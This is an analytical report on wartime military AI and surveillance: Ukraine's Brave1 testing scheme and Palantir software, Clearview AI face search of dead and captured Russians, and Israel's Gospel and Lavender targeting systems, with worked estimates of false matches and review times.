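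### Money and Brave1

In the first months of the war, Ukrainian officials took whatever companies offered, including cloud storage, satellite terminals, experimental drones and jamming kits. "In the beginning there was no process. There was chaos," Alex Bornyakov, a deputy minister of digital transformation, told Bergengruen. By the summer of 2022 officials wanted a defence industry that would outlast the war, modelled on Israel's. They first pitched this at a reconstruction conference in Lugano that July, asking for investment instead of donations, and then at trade fairs from San Francisco to Dubai. Fedorov, Bornyakov's minister, said, "Our big mission is to make Ukraine the world's tech R&D lab."

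The Ukrainian government gave special tax breaks to defence technology companies. A law that took effect in October 2025 created a regime called Defence City, which exempts qualifying arms makers from taxes on profits, land, property and pollution until 2036 or until Ukraine joins the European Union, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide*. Foreign investors, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, put more than $10 million into a Kyiv start-up accelerator called D3. By the defence ministry's count, Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers when the invasion began and, four years later, more than 500.

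In 2023 Fedorov and Bornyakov launched Brave1 because inventors were sending them more ideas than they could handle. Companies, start-ups and private citizens submit products through the online platform. Gwara Media's *Ukraine launches platform for testing foreign defense technologies on real battlefield* describes Brave1's help to developers as organisational, informational and financial. By early 2024 the platform had received more than 1,145 submissions, and Fedorov's office said soldiers were testing hundreds of them on the battlefield.

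Few of the submissions were contested AI. Besides drones, they included radios that resist jamming, mine-clearing equipment, software patches and a transcription program for Russian military slang, and a peacetime regulator would be unlikely to object to most of these. The total reflects Ukraine's openness to new products much more than the number of products that could not have been used elsewhere. It also counts submissions, and Fedorov's office did not say how many products passed their trials.

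### Test in Ukraine

On 17 July 2025 Brave1 announced Test in Ukraine, a scheme that lets foreign manufacturers test their products at the front. The announcement came at a US Army association's conference in Wiesbaden, Germany. The government's own account, published by Digital State UA, is headlined *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*, and Fedorov called Ukraine's way of working "R&D on the battlefield".

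A company can either send its own staff to test the product alongside Ukrainian soldiers, or ship the product, train the soldiers online and leave the trial to Brave1. Military goods need a permit from Ukraine's export control service, while other goods enter under ordinary customs rules. Prots explains in *Ukraine invites foreign defense companies to test weapons on the battlefield* that if a trial damages the equipment, the company can donate it to Ukraine or ship it home.

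If Brave1 runs the trial, the company gets a report with an analysis of its product's performance and the soldiers' comments. Ukraine gets an early look at what foreign companies are making. Artem Moroz, Brave1's head of investor relations, said "It gives us understanding of what technologies are available", while companies learn "what is really working on the front line". Moroz would not discuss costs or how the scheme would run in detail, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons*. The published terms offer companies findings about their own products, not a general right to Ukrainian combat footage. Lithuania's Innovation Agency, in *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*, warns companies that test directly with Ukrainian units that the information they gather may count as a state secret.

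Speed was part of the attraction. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones* (2025), Brave1 head Andrii Hrytseniuk said in August 2025 that in Ukraine "there's no need to wait months for testing permits". That is close to an official statement that the war makes permission to test easier to get, although he was referring to testing in general, not AI. Forty-five foreign companies had applied by then, including some from Australia, North America, Taiwan and Britain.

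The first trial was less like combat than the publicity suggested. The German arms manufacturer Diehl tested an unmanned ground vehicle at a training ground of Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade, in conditions that Digital State UA described as "closely resembling combat". Diehl heard from soldiers who knew such vehicles from the war, which it could not easily have done in Germany. The "Tested in Ukraine" stamp can cover anything from an afternoon in a field to months of fighting, so buyers cannot judge from the stamp alone how thoroughly a product was tested. Deborah Fairlamb, the investor who described the stamp's appeal to buyers, had an interest in its value.

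### Palantir's arrival

Alex Karp of Palantir walked across the Polish border into Ukraine on 1 June 2022 and met Zelensky and Fedorov in the presidential bunker the next day. Bergengruen reports that he was the first head of a major Western company to meet Zelensky since the invasion. Karp offered to open an office in Kyiv and to supply Palantir's software. The company charged nothing, although partner countries later paid it tens of millions of dollars towards the cost. By the autumn of 2023 its team of fewer than a dozen local employees was working directly with officials.

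The software spread from the army to civilian ministries. By early 2024 more than half a dozen agencies were using it, including the ministries of defence, economy and education. The economy ministry used it to decide which mined farmland to clear first, and the education ministry used it to map air-raid alerts, power cuts and the time pupils needed to reach a shelter. Prosecutors used it to link alleged war crimes to satellite images, troop movements and photographs from social media. Some of these projects handle personal data, while others handle hardly any. Mapping minefields, for instance, raises none of the objections that Amnesty International had made to Palantir's work for American immigration authorities.

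Because of the war, Ukraine's government was willing to try Palantir's software in many offices at once and with little delay, and at the start the government had little choice. The company already had military customers in peacetime, and Ukraine does not appear to have lifted any ban to let it in.

### From sensor to ranked options

The military version is a decision-support system. It collects satellite photographs, radar images that show the ground through cloud, heat readings that reveal artillery fire, drone video, public posts and reports from people on the spot, material that would otherwise sit in separate systems. One Palantir product, MetaConstellation, uses commercial satellites to give a nearly current picture of a chosen area. The decision-support system then puts everything on one map and searches for connections.

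Suppose a satellite detects heat beside a wood, a drone films wheel tracks there an hour later, and a villager has reported a gun at the same spot. Each clue alone is weak, but together they suggest an artillery position. AI models then present the attack options they rate most effective. According to The Insider's *General AI*, a newer Palantir product built around the kind of language model that powers chatbots lets an officer type a question and get several courses of action, each with a predicted result. The commander can order a strike, pass the position to another unit or do nothing. Palantir says its models learn from each strike.

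This saves a great deal of time. Bergengruen watched an engineer in Kyiv search material that would once have taken hundreds of people to analyse. But a ranking can be wrong if its inputs are wrong, and the commander cannot easily check those at speed. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, point out that such systems rely on probability and do not understand causes, and that social media posts, one of their sources, reflect what frightened or angry people chose to publish. They also doubt whether officers always have the skills to judge heavily marketed tools. They give no error rates, and neither Palantir nor Ukraine has published any that would settle how reliable the systems are.

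This process also shows that Karp's claim to most of the targeting in Ukraine is ambiguous. "Targeting" could mean choosing what to hit, or only that a Palantir product supplied a satellite image at some point before a strike. Bienvenue and colleagues describe how Delta, Ukraine's own battlefield map and command system, grew until most of the armed forces used it, which makes the first reading harder to believe. Karp has since praised Ukrainian developers for building one of the world's most advanced targeting systems, which The Insider reports they made largely themselves, with some support from Palantir.

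The evidence that the army uses the software at all is stronger. Fedorov has said that Palantir's systems help to analyse and plan long-range strikes inside Russia. He is not a neutral source, because he has courted the company for years, but he is an official describing a specific use. The evidence on Gotham, Palantir's best-known military product, is weaker. Its promotional video briefly shows a Ukrainian battlefield, but The Insider could not tell whether the scene came from real operations.

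### The case for opening the front

Ukrainian officials chose foreign companies' tools for their own army, to use on their own territory against an invader trying to overthrow their elected government. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, said of the summer of 2022 that "it was just a question of pure survival", and the Ukrainian officials who accepted the help said much the same. They were in a different position from the American troops who scanned the eyes of Iraqis and Afghans, and it would be unfair to describe Ukraine as a laboratory that foreign companies imposed on a helpless country.

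People also die because of delays. A year of trials protects soldiers from a faulty weapon but leaves them without a working one, and Russian jammers may have made a drone useless by the time it passes. In 2026 the government allowed the defence ministry to buy samples of new products for testing in combat, and Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko said that slow procedures had let inventions go out of date before the army could buy them in bulk, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine eases procurement rules for testing innovative weapons in combat*.

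It is much harder to say how many lives the new tools have saved. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, says that AI reduces the risk to soldiers, but gives no figure. The Insider reports that Ukraine raised the share of Russia's Shahed attack drones that it intercepted from 83 to 91 per cent in six months while Fedorov was defence minister. If so, the share getting through fell by almost half. AI-guided interceptors were part of that effort, but nobody has separated their contribution from that of other weapons and better organisation. Faster approval also means that soldiers now discover faults that state testers might have caught. The rules make manufacturers responsible for quality, which offers some protection but does little to help a crew once its drone has failed.

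Ukrainian officials grew less trusting after 2022. They became more selective about whom they let near the front and began to keep battlefield data for domestic industry. A senior Palantir executive leaving a meeting in Kyiv told Bergengruen, "Now it seems they're saying, 'You know, you're lucky to be here.'"

### Secrecy and dependence

Ukraine's agreements with Palantir are confidential. Anna Mysyshyn's German Marshall Fund paper, *Advanced Technologies in the War in Ukraine*, calls advanced technology "invaluable" to the country's defence but warns that secret agreements and powerful data-mining tools could lead to misuse and breaches of privacy. It recommends that Ukraine align its AI and data-protection laws with EU standards and assess the impact of such tools.

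An army has good reason to hide how it finds its targets. There seems to be less reason to hide what data a supplier may keep, whether it may train its products on that data, and what happens when the agreement ends. Russia would probably learn little from those terms, but without them Ukrainians cannot judge what their government gave in return for software it received for free.

The other worry is that armies will come to depend on their software suppliers. Bienvenue and colleagues argue that companies like Palantir differ from traditional arms makers because they keep control of the software an army relies on to make decisions. A supplier can stop updating software or withdraw it, whereas a tank keeps working without its maker's support, at least until it needs parts. Rita Konaev of Georgetown University raised the same concern about companies that now say their aims match American policy,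 asking "but what happens when they don't?"

Ukraine uses Delta to keep its battlefield map under its own control. This reduces the risk that a foreign supplier could switch off the army's command system, but Delta cannot supply everything the army needs. Ukraine has also relied on American companies for satellite images and on SpaceX's Starlink network for communications.

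## Identifying the dead and the captured in Ukraine, from March 2022

Unlike most products that Ukraine let in after the invasion, such as jamming kits and minefield maps, Clearview AI's face search already had a bad reputation that the war could repair. The New York company, founded in 2017, copied photographs of faces from social networks and other public websites without asking anyone, and sold searches of the collection to police forces. It worked in near secrecy until a New York Times investigation exposed it in 2020. Bergengruen (2023), in *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, counts more than 600 law enforcement agencies among its clients, including the FBI. Facebook, Google and Twitter told it to stop taking pictures from their sites.

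In February 2021 Canada's privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview had collected Canadians' faces unlawfully, and called the practice mass surveillance. In November Australia's information commissioner ordered the company to stop collecting Australians' faces and destroy those it held. In December the French regulator gave it two months to stop and delete its data. According to ActuIA, the French case came from complaints that Privacy International and allied groups filed in five European countries in May, when the database was growing toward ten billion pictures. Clearview maintained that it had done nothing illegal, and it was still contesting a British fine in October 2026 (Burt 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

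None of these regulators had authority in Ukraine, which was not in the European Union. No Ukrainian body had ruled on Clearview either, so there was no ban to lift. The war gave the company a government customer that urgently needed help and had little reason to care about French or Canadian rulings.

### The offer

Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, had watched videos of captured Russian soldiers whom Russia dismissed as actors, and thought a face search could show who they were. Lee Wolosky, a former American diplomat on Clearview's advisory board, passed Ton-That's letter to Ukrainian officials. The letter offered the tool free for identifying possible spies as well as the dead, according to The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Goes to War* (2022). Ukraine's defence ministry began using the tool on 12 March, according to Ton-That in Reuters' *Ukraine has started using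 Clearview AI’s facial recognition during war* (2022).

Later that month Ton-That trained 85 police officers over Zoom. Halfway through, one of them shared his screen to show two dead Russians he had already identified. On 21 March the national police had photographs of two more dead soldiers. Only one wore identifying patches, so the police ran the other's face through the app, which returned pictures of a similar-looking 33-year-old man from Ulyanovsk, wearing a paratrooper's uniform and holding a gun. An official told The New York Times that the police had tried to reach the man's relatives but got no reply.

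### How a face search works

Face search means comparing one photograph with a large database to find the likeliest identities. The software finds the face in the picture and rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network, trained on many pictures of the same people, then converts the face into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the width of the nose, but because of the training, two pictures of one person usually produce lists that are closer together than those from pictures of different people. The software measures the distance between the new list and every stored list, and returns the pictures within a set distance, called the threshold, with the nearest first. Each picture comes with a link to the web page it was taken from, and the name comes from that page.

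Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a stricter one returns fewer strangers but misses more of the people who are in the database.

Strangers are a serious problem because the database is so large. Suppose it holds ten billion pictures and the software wrongly accepts one comparison in a billion. The rate is a round number for illustration, not Clearview's own. One search makes ten billion comparisons, so on average it returns

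10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10 wrong faces.

If the dead man has one picture in the database and the search finds it, his picture is one of about eleven results. If he has none, all of the roughly ten results are wrong. About one search in 22,000 would return no wrong faces. Clearview's database reached 20 billion pictures by spring 2022 and 40 billion by late 2023. With the same threshold, the average number of wrong faces per search would have grown to 20 and then 40.

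In practice the problem is smaller, because the right face usually ranks near the top when the photograph is good. Investigators can also consider only pictures from Russian sites. About two billion of Clearview's pictures came from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, and searching only those would cut the ten wrong faces to two. But wrong matches are more likely among young men from the same region, who look more alike than two people picked at random, and more likely still among brothers. Clearview advertises an accuracy of 99.85 per cent, but nobody can calculate from that figure how many wrong faces a search returns along with the right one.

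The remedy for false matches is evidence that does not depend on the face. Clayton, reporting for the BBC in April 2022, describes a body found in Kharkiv with head injuries and a tattoo on the left shoulder. The search returned several pictures of a similar-looking man, including one in which he was shirtless and had the same tattoo. If one man in ten thousand has that design in that place, checking for it reduces the expected number of false matches from ten to 0.001. The evidence for the man from Ulyanovsk is weaker, because a profile picture with a uniform and a gun fits a very large number of Russian men his age.

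Documents can mislead too. The Moscow Times' *Amid Official Silence, Russian Soldiers’ Families Get Answers From the Enemy*, first published in June 2022, describes a Ukrainian woman who found a Russian soldier's phone book in a town Russian troops had just left, and called his mother. A few days later the mother learned that her son was alive and had lost the book in the retreat.

### Why a dead face is harder

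Face-search software learns mostly from pictures of living people. Richard Bassed, who heads forensic medicine at Monash University in Australia and has researched the technology, said in *Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, minister says* (Dave, 2022) that clouded eyes, injuries and expressionless faces could make it unreliable on the dead. Decay then swells the features and discolours the skin. These changes increase the difference between the numbers the software computes from a dead man's face and those it computes from photographs of him alive. His own picture may drop out of the results while pictures of strangers remain, and an officer who wants a name may accept the closest match among them.

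There is little evidence on how well facial recognition identifies the dead. Clearview told Ukraine that its software worked "effectively regardless of facial damage", but AFP could not verify this, according to The Moscow Times' *Complex questions as face recognition tech joins Ukraine war* (2022). Research for the US Department of Energy suggested that the method may be less effective on the dead, according to a law journal's post, *Ukraine's Defense Ministry Uses Controversial Facial Recognition Software*. WIRED's *In Ukraine, Identifying the Dead Comes at a Human Rights Cost* (2023) mentions one small study with "promising" results even on decomposing faces, but it also quotes Luis Fondebrider, a former head of forensic services at the ICRC, as saying the technology "lacks scientific credibility". The US military's medical examiners had not adopted it. Sarah Ashbridge, an expert on recovering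 dead soldiers at the Royal United Services Institute, expected a "significant percentage of wrong identifications", and more of them as the weather warmed.

By contrast, Leonid Tymchenko, Ukraine's deputy interior minister, said the search often succeeded with grainy pictures of men whose eyes were closed or whose faces were partly burned. By his account the Ukrainians were identifying hundreds of Russians, living and dead, every day, so his impression carries some weight. But a convincing profile can seem like a success even when it belongs to the wrong man, and Bergengruen reports no comparison of the matches with DNA.

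### How many people

The Washington Post's April 2022 article *Ukraine is scanning faces of dead Russians, then contacting the mothers* gave the figures that other outlets repeated most. The circulating totals come from different people and cover different things.

| Date | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2022 | More than 200 accounts at five agencies, more than 5,000 searches | The New York Times, which had emails from Clearview |
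| Mid-April 2022 | More than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russians | The Washington Post, naming no counter |
| Mid-April 2022 | 582 families told of a death | The IT Army, volunteer hackers who take direction from the government |
| May 2022 | About 300 cases identified | Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister, to CNN |
| November 2023 | 1,500 officials in 18 agencies, 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials identified | Bergengruen, after interviews with officials and Clearview |
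| November 2023 | At least 350,000 searches | Clearview |

IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022), a privacy association's summary of the Post's report, misreported 8,600 searches on the dead or captured as 8,600 soldiers killed. The two figures differ because an official may search the same face several times, and many searches identify no one. The IT Army's figure of 582 families and Fedorov's figure of 300 cases a month later cannot both be full counts of the same thing.

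The figure of 230,000 is the hardest to believe as a count of confirmed identities. If each of the 350,000 searches concerned a different person, two out of three would have had to identify a Russian soldier or official. But the searches also covered travellers at checkpoints, citizens who had lost their papers, missing children and drug dealers. "Identified" probably means that the software returned a plausible name. Photographs showing several people could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Neither Ukraine nor Clearview seems to have published a later total or any count of mistakes, and no outside body has measured how often the identifications were wrong.

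### Returning the dead

Fedorov said his ministry looked for dead Russian soldiers' social media accounts and wrote to their relatives so that the families could collect the bodies, "as a courtesy to the mothers of those soldiers". He told Reuters that families had claimed a "high" share of the identified men, but the news agency could not confirm this. A Kremlin spokesperson replied that too many fakes came out of Ukraine.

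The law of war supports this use. The First Geneva Convention obliges each party to record anything that may help to identify the enemy's dead. Graf and Neumann (2022), lawyers at the Ruhr University Bochum, point out that the convention's list of particulars is only illustrative, so it leaves room for methods invented after 1949. They think one could even argue that states must use face search where they can, but they would make it an additional tool rather than the standard one because it produces false matches. They also cite the ICRC's commentary, which holds that a state's data protection law must not prevent it from identifying the dead. This answers an objection to Ukraine's use of the pictures, but it does not make lawful the way a private company gathered billions of them, nearly all of people with no part in the war.

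Scanning a face does not mutilate or rob the body, and Graf and Neumann find the practice compatible with the respect owed to the dead.

After four years of war, face search was still not the usual way to identify the dead. Meduza's *The person is gone but their watch is still counting time* (2023) describes police units and volunteers digging up hastily buried bodies, which Ukrainian law requires them to exhume, examine and identify before reburial or return. In October 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the presidential office, said that Russia had returned more than 26,000 bodies and remains to Ukraine, and that a "significant portion" had not yet been identified. The government then put all its regional teams under one set of rules for examinations, biological samples and records. *Ukraine adopts unified rules for identifying dead civilians and soldiers* (Farrell, 2026) explains the difficulty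 of matching DNA to relatives' samples and does not mention face search. Face search has an advantage mainly with the enemy's dead, because, as Ton-That put it, "you don't have a database of your enemies".

### Photographs sent to the families

The IT Army told families where bodies lay and also sent them photographs of the corpses. In a video quoted in Quay's *Ukraine uses facial recognition to send photos of dead Russian soldiers*, it said that Russian mothers had stopped the first Chechen war and called on Russians to "stop killing your children now". Fedorov told CNN that the two goals were to counter Russian propaganda and to let families fetch the bodies, according to a partial transcript in Slashdot's *How Ukraine Uses Facial Recognition Technology to Identify Dead Russian Soldiers*. He estimated that 80 per cent of the families who answered threatened to come to Ukraine and kill.

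Ton-That said Clearview had given no accounts to the IT Army, and that Ukrainian officials had assured him this was not their procedure. That is hard to reconcile with the statements of Fedorov, who told CNN "We send messages to their friends and relatives" and defended the practice when asked why Ukraine sent them photographs of the dead.

Under the Geneva Conventions, each side passes what it knows about the dead to the other side's information bureau, directly or through the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency, and the dead soldier's own country tells the family. Graf and Neumann found nothing in the conventions, the commentaries or state practice about an enemy writing to relatives. They doubt that sending families photographs of the dead amounts to inhuman treatment under the European Convention on Human Rights, but argue that it violates the right to private and family life. A false match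 makes this worse, because a family may grieve for a son who is still alive.

Graf and Neumann's argument has two weak points. First, the families lived in Russia, and the European Court of Human Rights mostly limits a state's duties to people under its control. Graf and Neumann set this question aside. Second, Ukraine had derogated from the right to private life in February 2022. However, a derogation excuses only what an emergency strictly requires, and it is difficult to see how sending a family a picture of a corpse could meet that test.

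Ukraine's better defence of sending families pictures of their dead is that the lawful way to notify them depended on Russia. By June 2022 Russia had not updated its death toll since March, and independent counts were more than twice as high. The family of Amir Shaikenov, a Russian paratrooper, learned of his death from a photograph taken in Bucha that they saw on social media. A mother may prefer a brutal message to years of official silence. But Ukraine could have told families without sending the pictures, or waited for them to ask. The Kyiv Independent's *Over 111,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* reports that by June 2025 more than 100,000 Russian families had asked a Ukrainian-run service for news of missing soldiers.

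Stephanie Hare, a surveillance researcher in London, called Ukraine's messages to the families of dead Russian soldiers "classic psychological warfare" and asked what people would say if Russian soldiers did the same to Ukrainian mothers. No army appears to have claimed a right to send such messages since. If a norm was changing, it was through the practice of one side, Ukraine, which defended the messages by pointing to Russian lies.

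### Prisoners

The Third Geneva Convention requires a prisoner of war to give only his name, rank, date of birth and serial number, and forbids captors to coerce him into giving more. It also requires captors to use "all possible means" to identify prisoners who are too ill or badly hurt to speak. Matching a prisoner's face against public photographs involves no coercion, so it breaks neither rule. But it can reveal far more than those four details, including his friends, family and politics, which an interrogator could use against him.

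The convention also protects prisoners from insults and public curiosity. Ukraine's interior ministry ran a Telegram channel that showed unidentified Russians, both captured and dead, and invited relatives to claim them. The ICRC holds that captors should not normally publish pictures that identify individual prisoners, with narrow exceptions such as the prisoner's own vital interest. Ukraine could argue that showing a prisoner to his mother serves his interest, but the channel showed him to everyone, including neighbours and officials who might punish his family.

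Ton-That's original purpose also required making captured men's identities public, to prove to the world that they were soldiers and not actors.

### Checkpoints, suspects and children

Identifying the dead provided a successful demonstration of the tool and a use that officials were happy to discuss, but other uses did not depend on it. The Reuters report of 13 March already mentioned checkpoints, and the offer letter mentioned spies. There is still some evidence that identifying the dead helped the tool spread. According to Ton-That, the defence ministry tested it on dead soldiers' faces, was "pleasantly surprised", and encouraged other agencies to try it. WIRED's essay goes further and argues that a humane use gave cover to others. Early in the war Fedorov had told an interviewer that most uses "would not be public" and then offered the identification of dead and captured Russians as a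 "sneak peek".

Mistakes do more harm at a checkpoint. When police scan a corpse in Russian uniform, they already have good reason to think he was a Russian soldier, and they only need the search to find out which one. But almost nobody who drives up to a checkpoint is a Russian infiltrator. At the illustrative rate used above, a search of the two billion VKontakte pictures returns two wrong faces on average, and about six in seven innocent travellers would resemble at least one stranger on a Russian site. A stricter threshold would lower that share but let more infiltrators through. Ton-That described the danger himself in The Record's *At war with facial recognition*, imagining someone detained as a traitor because of incorrect information. His safeguards were training, a form that asks for a case number and type of crime, and administrators who can audit the searches. The administrators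 work for the agencies they audit, and at the time of the interview in 2022, Clearview had not withdrawn anyone's access.

Wartime checks on travellers rest on a state's ordinary power to protect itself, not on the duty to identify the dead. For Ukraine's own citizens, they rest on the country's constitution and human rights law, as both applied after the derogation.

War crimes cases have a firmer basis, since the Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches. On 2 May 2022 prosecutors named their first suspect in the killings at Bucha, citing the evidence collected, a victim's testimony and facial recognition, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Bucha murders* (2022). A prosecutor told CNN of a soldier whom the technology had picked out first, and whom witnesses then recognised from photographs. In that order, the witnesses' recognition is not independent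 evidence, because a search through billions of faces finds the people who look most like the man on the video, and a witness may well recognise the wrong one in good faith. Investigators need something else that places the man there, such as phone records, a unit roster or another soldier's statement, and they seem to know this. Three years later they had identified 13 Russian commanders they hold responsible for Bucha, and The Sunday Times' *Putin's men unmasked* lists face recognition as one method alongside witnesses, prisoners' interviews and security cameras.

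Crimea's prosecutors used Clearview to identify more than 70 members of a militia that had helped Russia occupy the peninsula, and arrested some when they entered Ukrainian-held territory. They also traced 198 children who had been taken from Ukrainian orphanages and shelters, using pictures on Russian social media that often showed the children with their adoptive parents. The search for the children is the strongest case for the tool, because Russia was hiding them, other methods had little information to use, and matches could be checked before anybody acted on them. People who want Ukraine to give up Clearview need to propose another way to find these children.

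Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation used the same accounts to find business owners who still traded with Russia, and drug dealers whose cases had nothing to do with the war. Its head of IT called the tool "an integral part of our work". This comes close to normalisation in the sense relevant here, because he no longer gave the war as the reason for using it. In April 2023 Fedorov spoke of extending Clearview to customs and banking. Tetiana Avdieieva, a lawyer at Digital Security Lab Ukraine, objected that officials would not say how long they kept the data, that the country's privacy law was out of date, and that a later government could use the tool against activists. The officials Bergengruen met answered by pointing to results. Tymchenko said Russian soldiers had begun to wear masks in summer heat because they feared being recognised. If so, fear of the searches also made those soldiers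 harder to prosecute.

### The journalists' alternative

Investigators outside government did much of the same work without Clearview. FindClone, a Russian service, lets paying users search photographs from VKontakte by face. Aric Toler, then research director at Bellingcat, an investigative group based in the Netherlands, preferred it to its rivals. He used it on a three-hour video of men in uniform packing televisions, car batteries and an electric scooter at a courier office in Belarus, and identified several as Russian soldiers sending loot home. Bellingcat had already used face recognition in 2019 to help identify a man who filmed the torture and killing of a prisoner in Syria.

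Judging by FindClone, Ukrainian police could probably have named many dead Russians from the same social network without Clearview. Clearview added a larger collection, free accounts for hundreds of officials, training, and a supplier that Russia could not shut down. Sanctions had made it hard to pay a Russian company, and in April 2022 Toler was trying to renew his FindClone subscription with a friend's bank card from Kyrgyzstan.

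Journalists have also misidentified people. In March 2022 the Russian embassy in London posted a video of a woman who said she was in Mariupol and blamed Ukrainian troops for blowing up the theatre there. Within half an hour a Dutch journalist, Henk van Ess, had named her on Twitter as a woman from Magadan, in Russia's far east. AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters* reports that he had the wrong person. Toler said that "it's easy to misfire", but thought that investigators had learned to corroborate their matches and were more often right than wrong. Van Ess made his mistake in public, where other people could check it, but hardly anyone is in a position to notice when a Ukrainian officer makes the same mistake at a checkpoint or in a message to a mother in Siberia.

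## Machine-generated targets and face recognition in Gaza, 2023 to 2025

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed Islamist movement that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 240 hostages. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and then a ground invasion. Its army used decision-support systems to suggest what and whom to strike, and people gave the orders. According to Israeli intelligence officers, a wrong name on a computer-generated list could lead the army to bomb a family's home at night. The army and its critics disagree about how much the people giving the orders decided for themselves.

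### Buildings, people and homes

The Israeli army uses a program called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to pick out buildings as targets. According to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, Gospel's recommendations include the homes of suspected members of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. On 2 November 2023 the army announced that it was using the program to "produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had already told an Israeli newspaper that the AI-based targets division the army set up in 2019 generated 100 new targets a day in the war of May 2021. The army had once produced about 50 a year for Gaza, he said.

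+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes a program that selects people as potential targets, relying mainly on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war. They said engineers gave the program data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which features set them apart. It then looked for those features in nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, whom Israel keeps under mass surveillance, and gave each a score from 1 to 100. Everyone above a chosen cut-off was selected.

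Less is known about which features Lavender uses than most retellings suggest. The officers mentioned communication patterns and phones that had once belonged to a militant. The best-known examples, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones every few months, come from a book that the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, published under a pen name in 2021. The book explains how to build such a machine but does not mention Lavender.

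The third program, "Where's Daddy?", follows people officers have already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family's home. The unnamed officers are the only source for its existence. One of them recalled adding about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen that day.

Fortune (2024) could not verify the sources' claims and noted that the investigation named none of them. Anonymous testimony about secret work deserves caution, but these witnesses are more credible than most. Yuval Abraham, who reported the investigation for *+972* and *Local Call*, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network that some of his sources are whistleblowers, while others talk openly because they think the war justifies everything the army did. Those who defend the army have little reason to invent details that embarrass it. A senior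 officer whom *+972* calls B. defended the program, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

### What 37,000 names and 20 seconds amount to

B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the program's list without examining the raw intelligence. Taking those figures at face value, the number of people wrongly marked is

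37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700.

A sample of several hundred gives only a rough estimate. If the sample had 300 names, the true error rate could easily lie between 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, a much looser test than the law of war allows. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so its employees included police officers and civil defence workers, whom the law generally protects as civilians. A source who had worked with the army's data scientists said they trained Lavender partly on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. This would have taught the program to treat ordinary civilian habits as suspicious. Officers also lowered the cut-off on days they ran short of targets. If the scores were at all accurate, the names this added were less reliable than those above the old cut-off, and the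 90 per cent figure no longer applied.

Another reason to doubt the 90 per cent accuracy figure is that it would mean 33,300 of the 37,000 people marked were militants, while +972 reported that Israel estimated Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad may make up the difference, or the army may have used a broad definition of a militant.

B. spent about 20 seconds on each name. At that speed, reviewing the whole list takes

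37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours.

Twenty-six officers could finish it in one eight-hour day. If each name took an hour, 100 officers would need more than six weeks.

B. used the 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. The military wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant that the program had made a mistake. The check could catch cases where a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not cases where he had given it to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this second kind. The check also could not identify other civilian men marked in error, such as policemen or men who shared a militant's name and nickname.

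Human review of a machine-generated target is useful only if it draws on evidence that did not go into the machine's score. Before the war, officers had to establish separately that a man was a senior commander, where he lived and when he was at home, and they did this for a few dozen people. An officer who approves dozens of names a day, nine in ten of them supposedly right, rarely learns which ones were wrong, so he has little reason to become more careful. The legal scholar Emelie Andersin argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that checking only a target's sex can never satisfy the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, which seems right given how the officers describe their checks.

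### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that the "system" in question was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers were free to attack. The IDF said that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

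Part of the IDF's account is hard to reconcile with a public lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants and ranked the results. He said the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. The army may have abandoned the system by October 2023, or may not regard a ranking as a prediction. The officer did agree with the IDF that people, not machines, take the final decision.

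In the rest of its reply, the IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did on their shifts. Both accounts could be accurate if commanders let the directives lapse under pressure.

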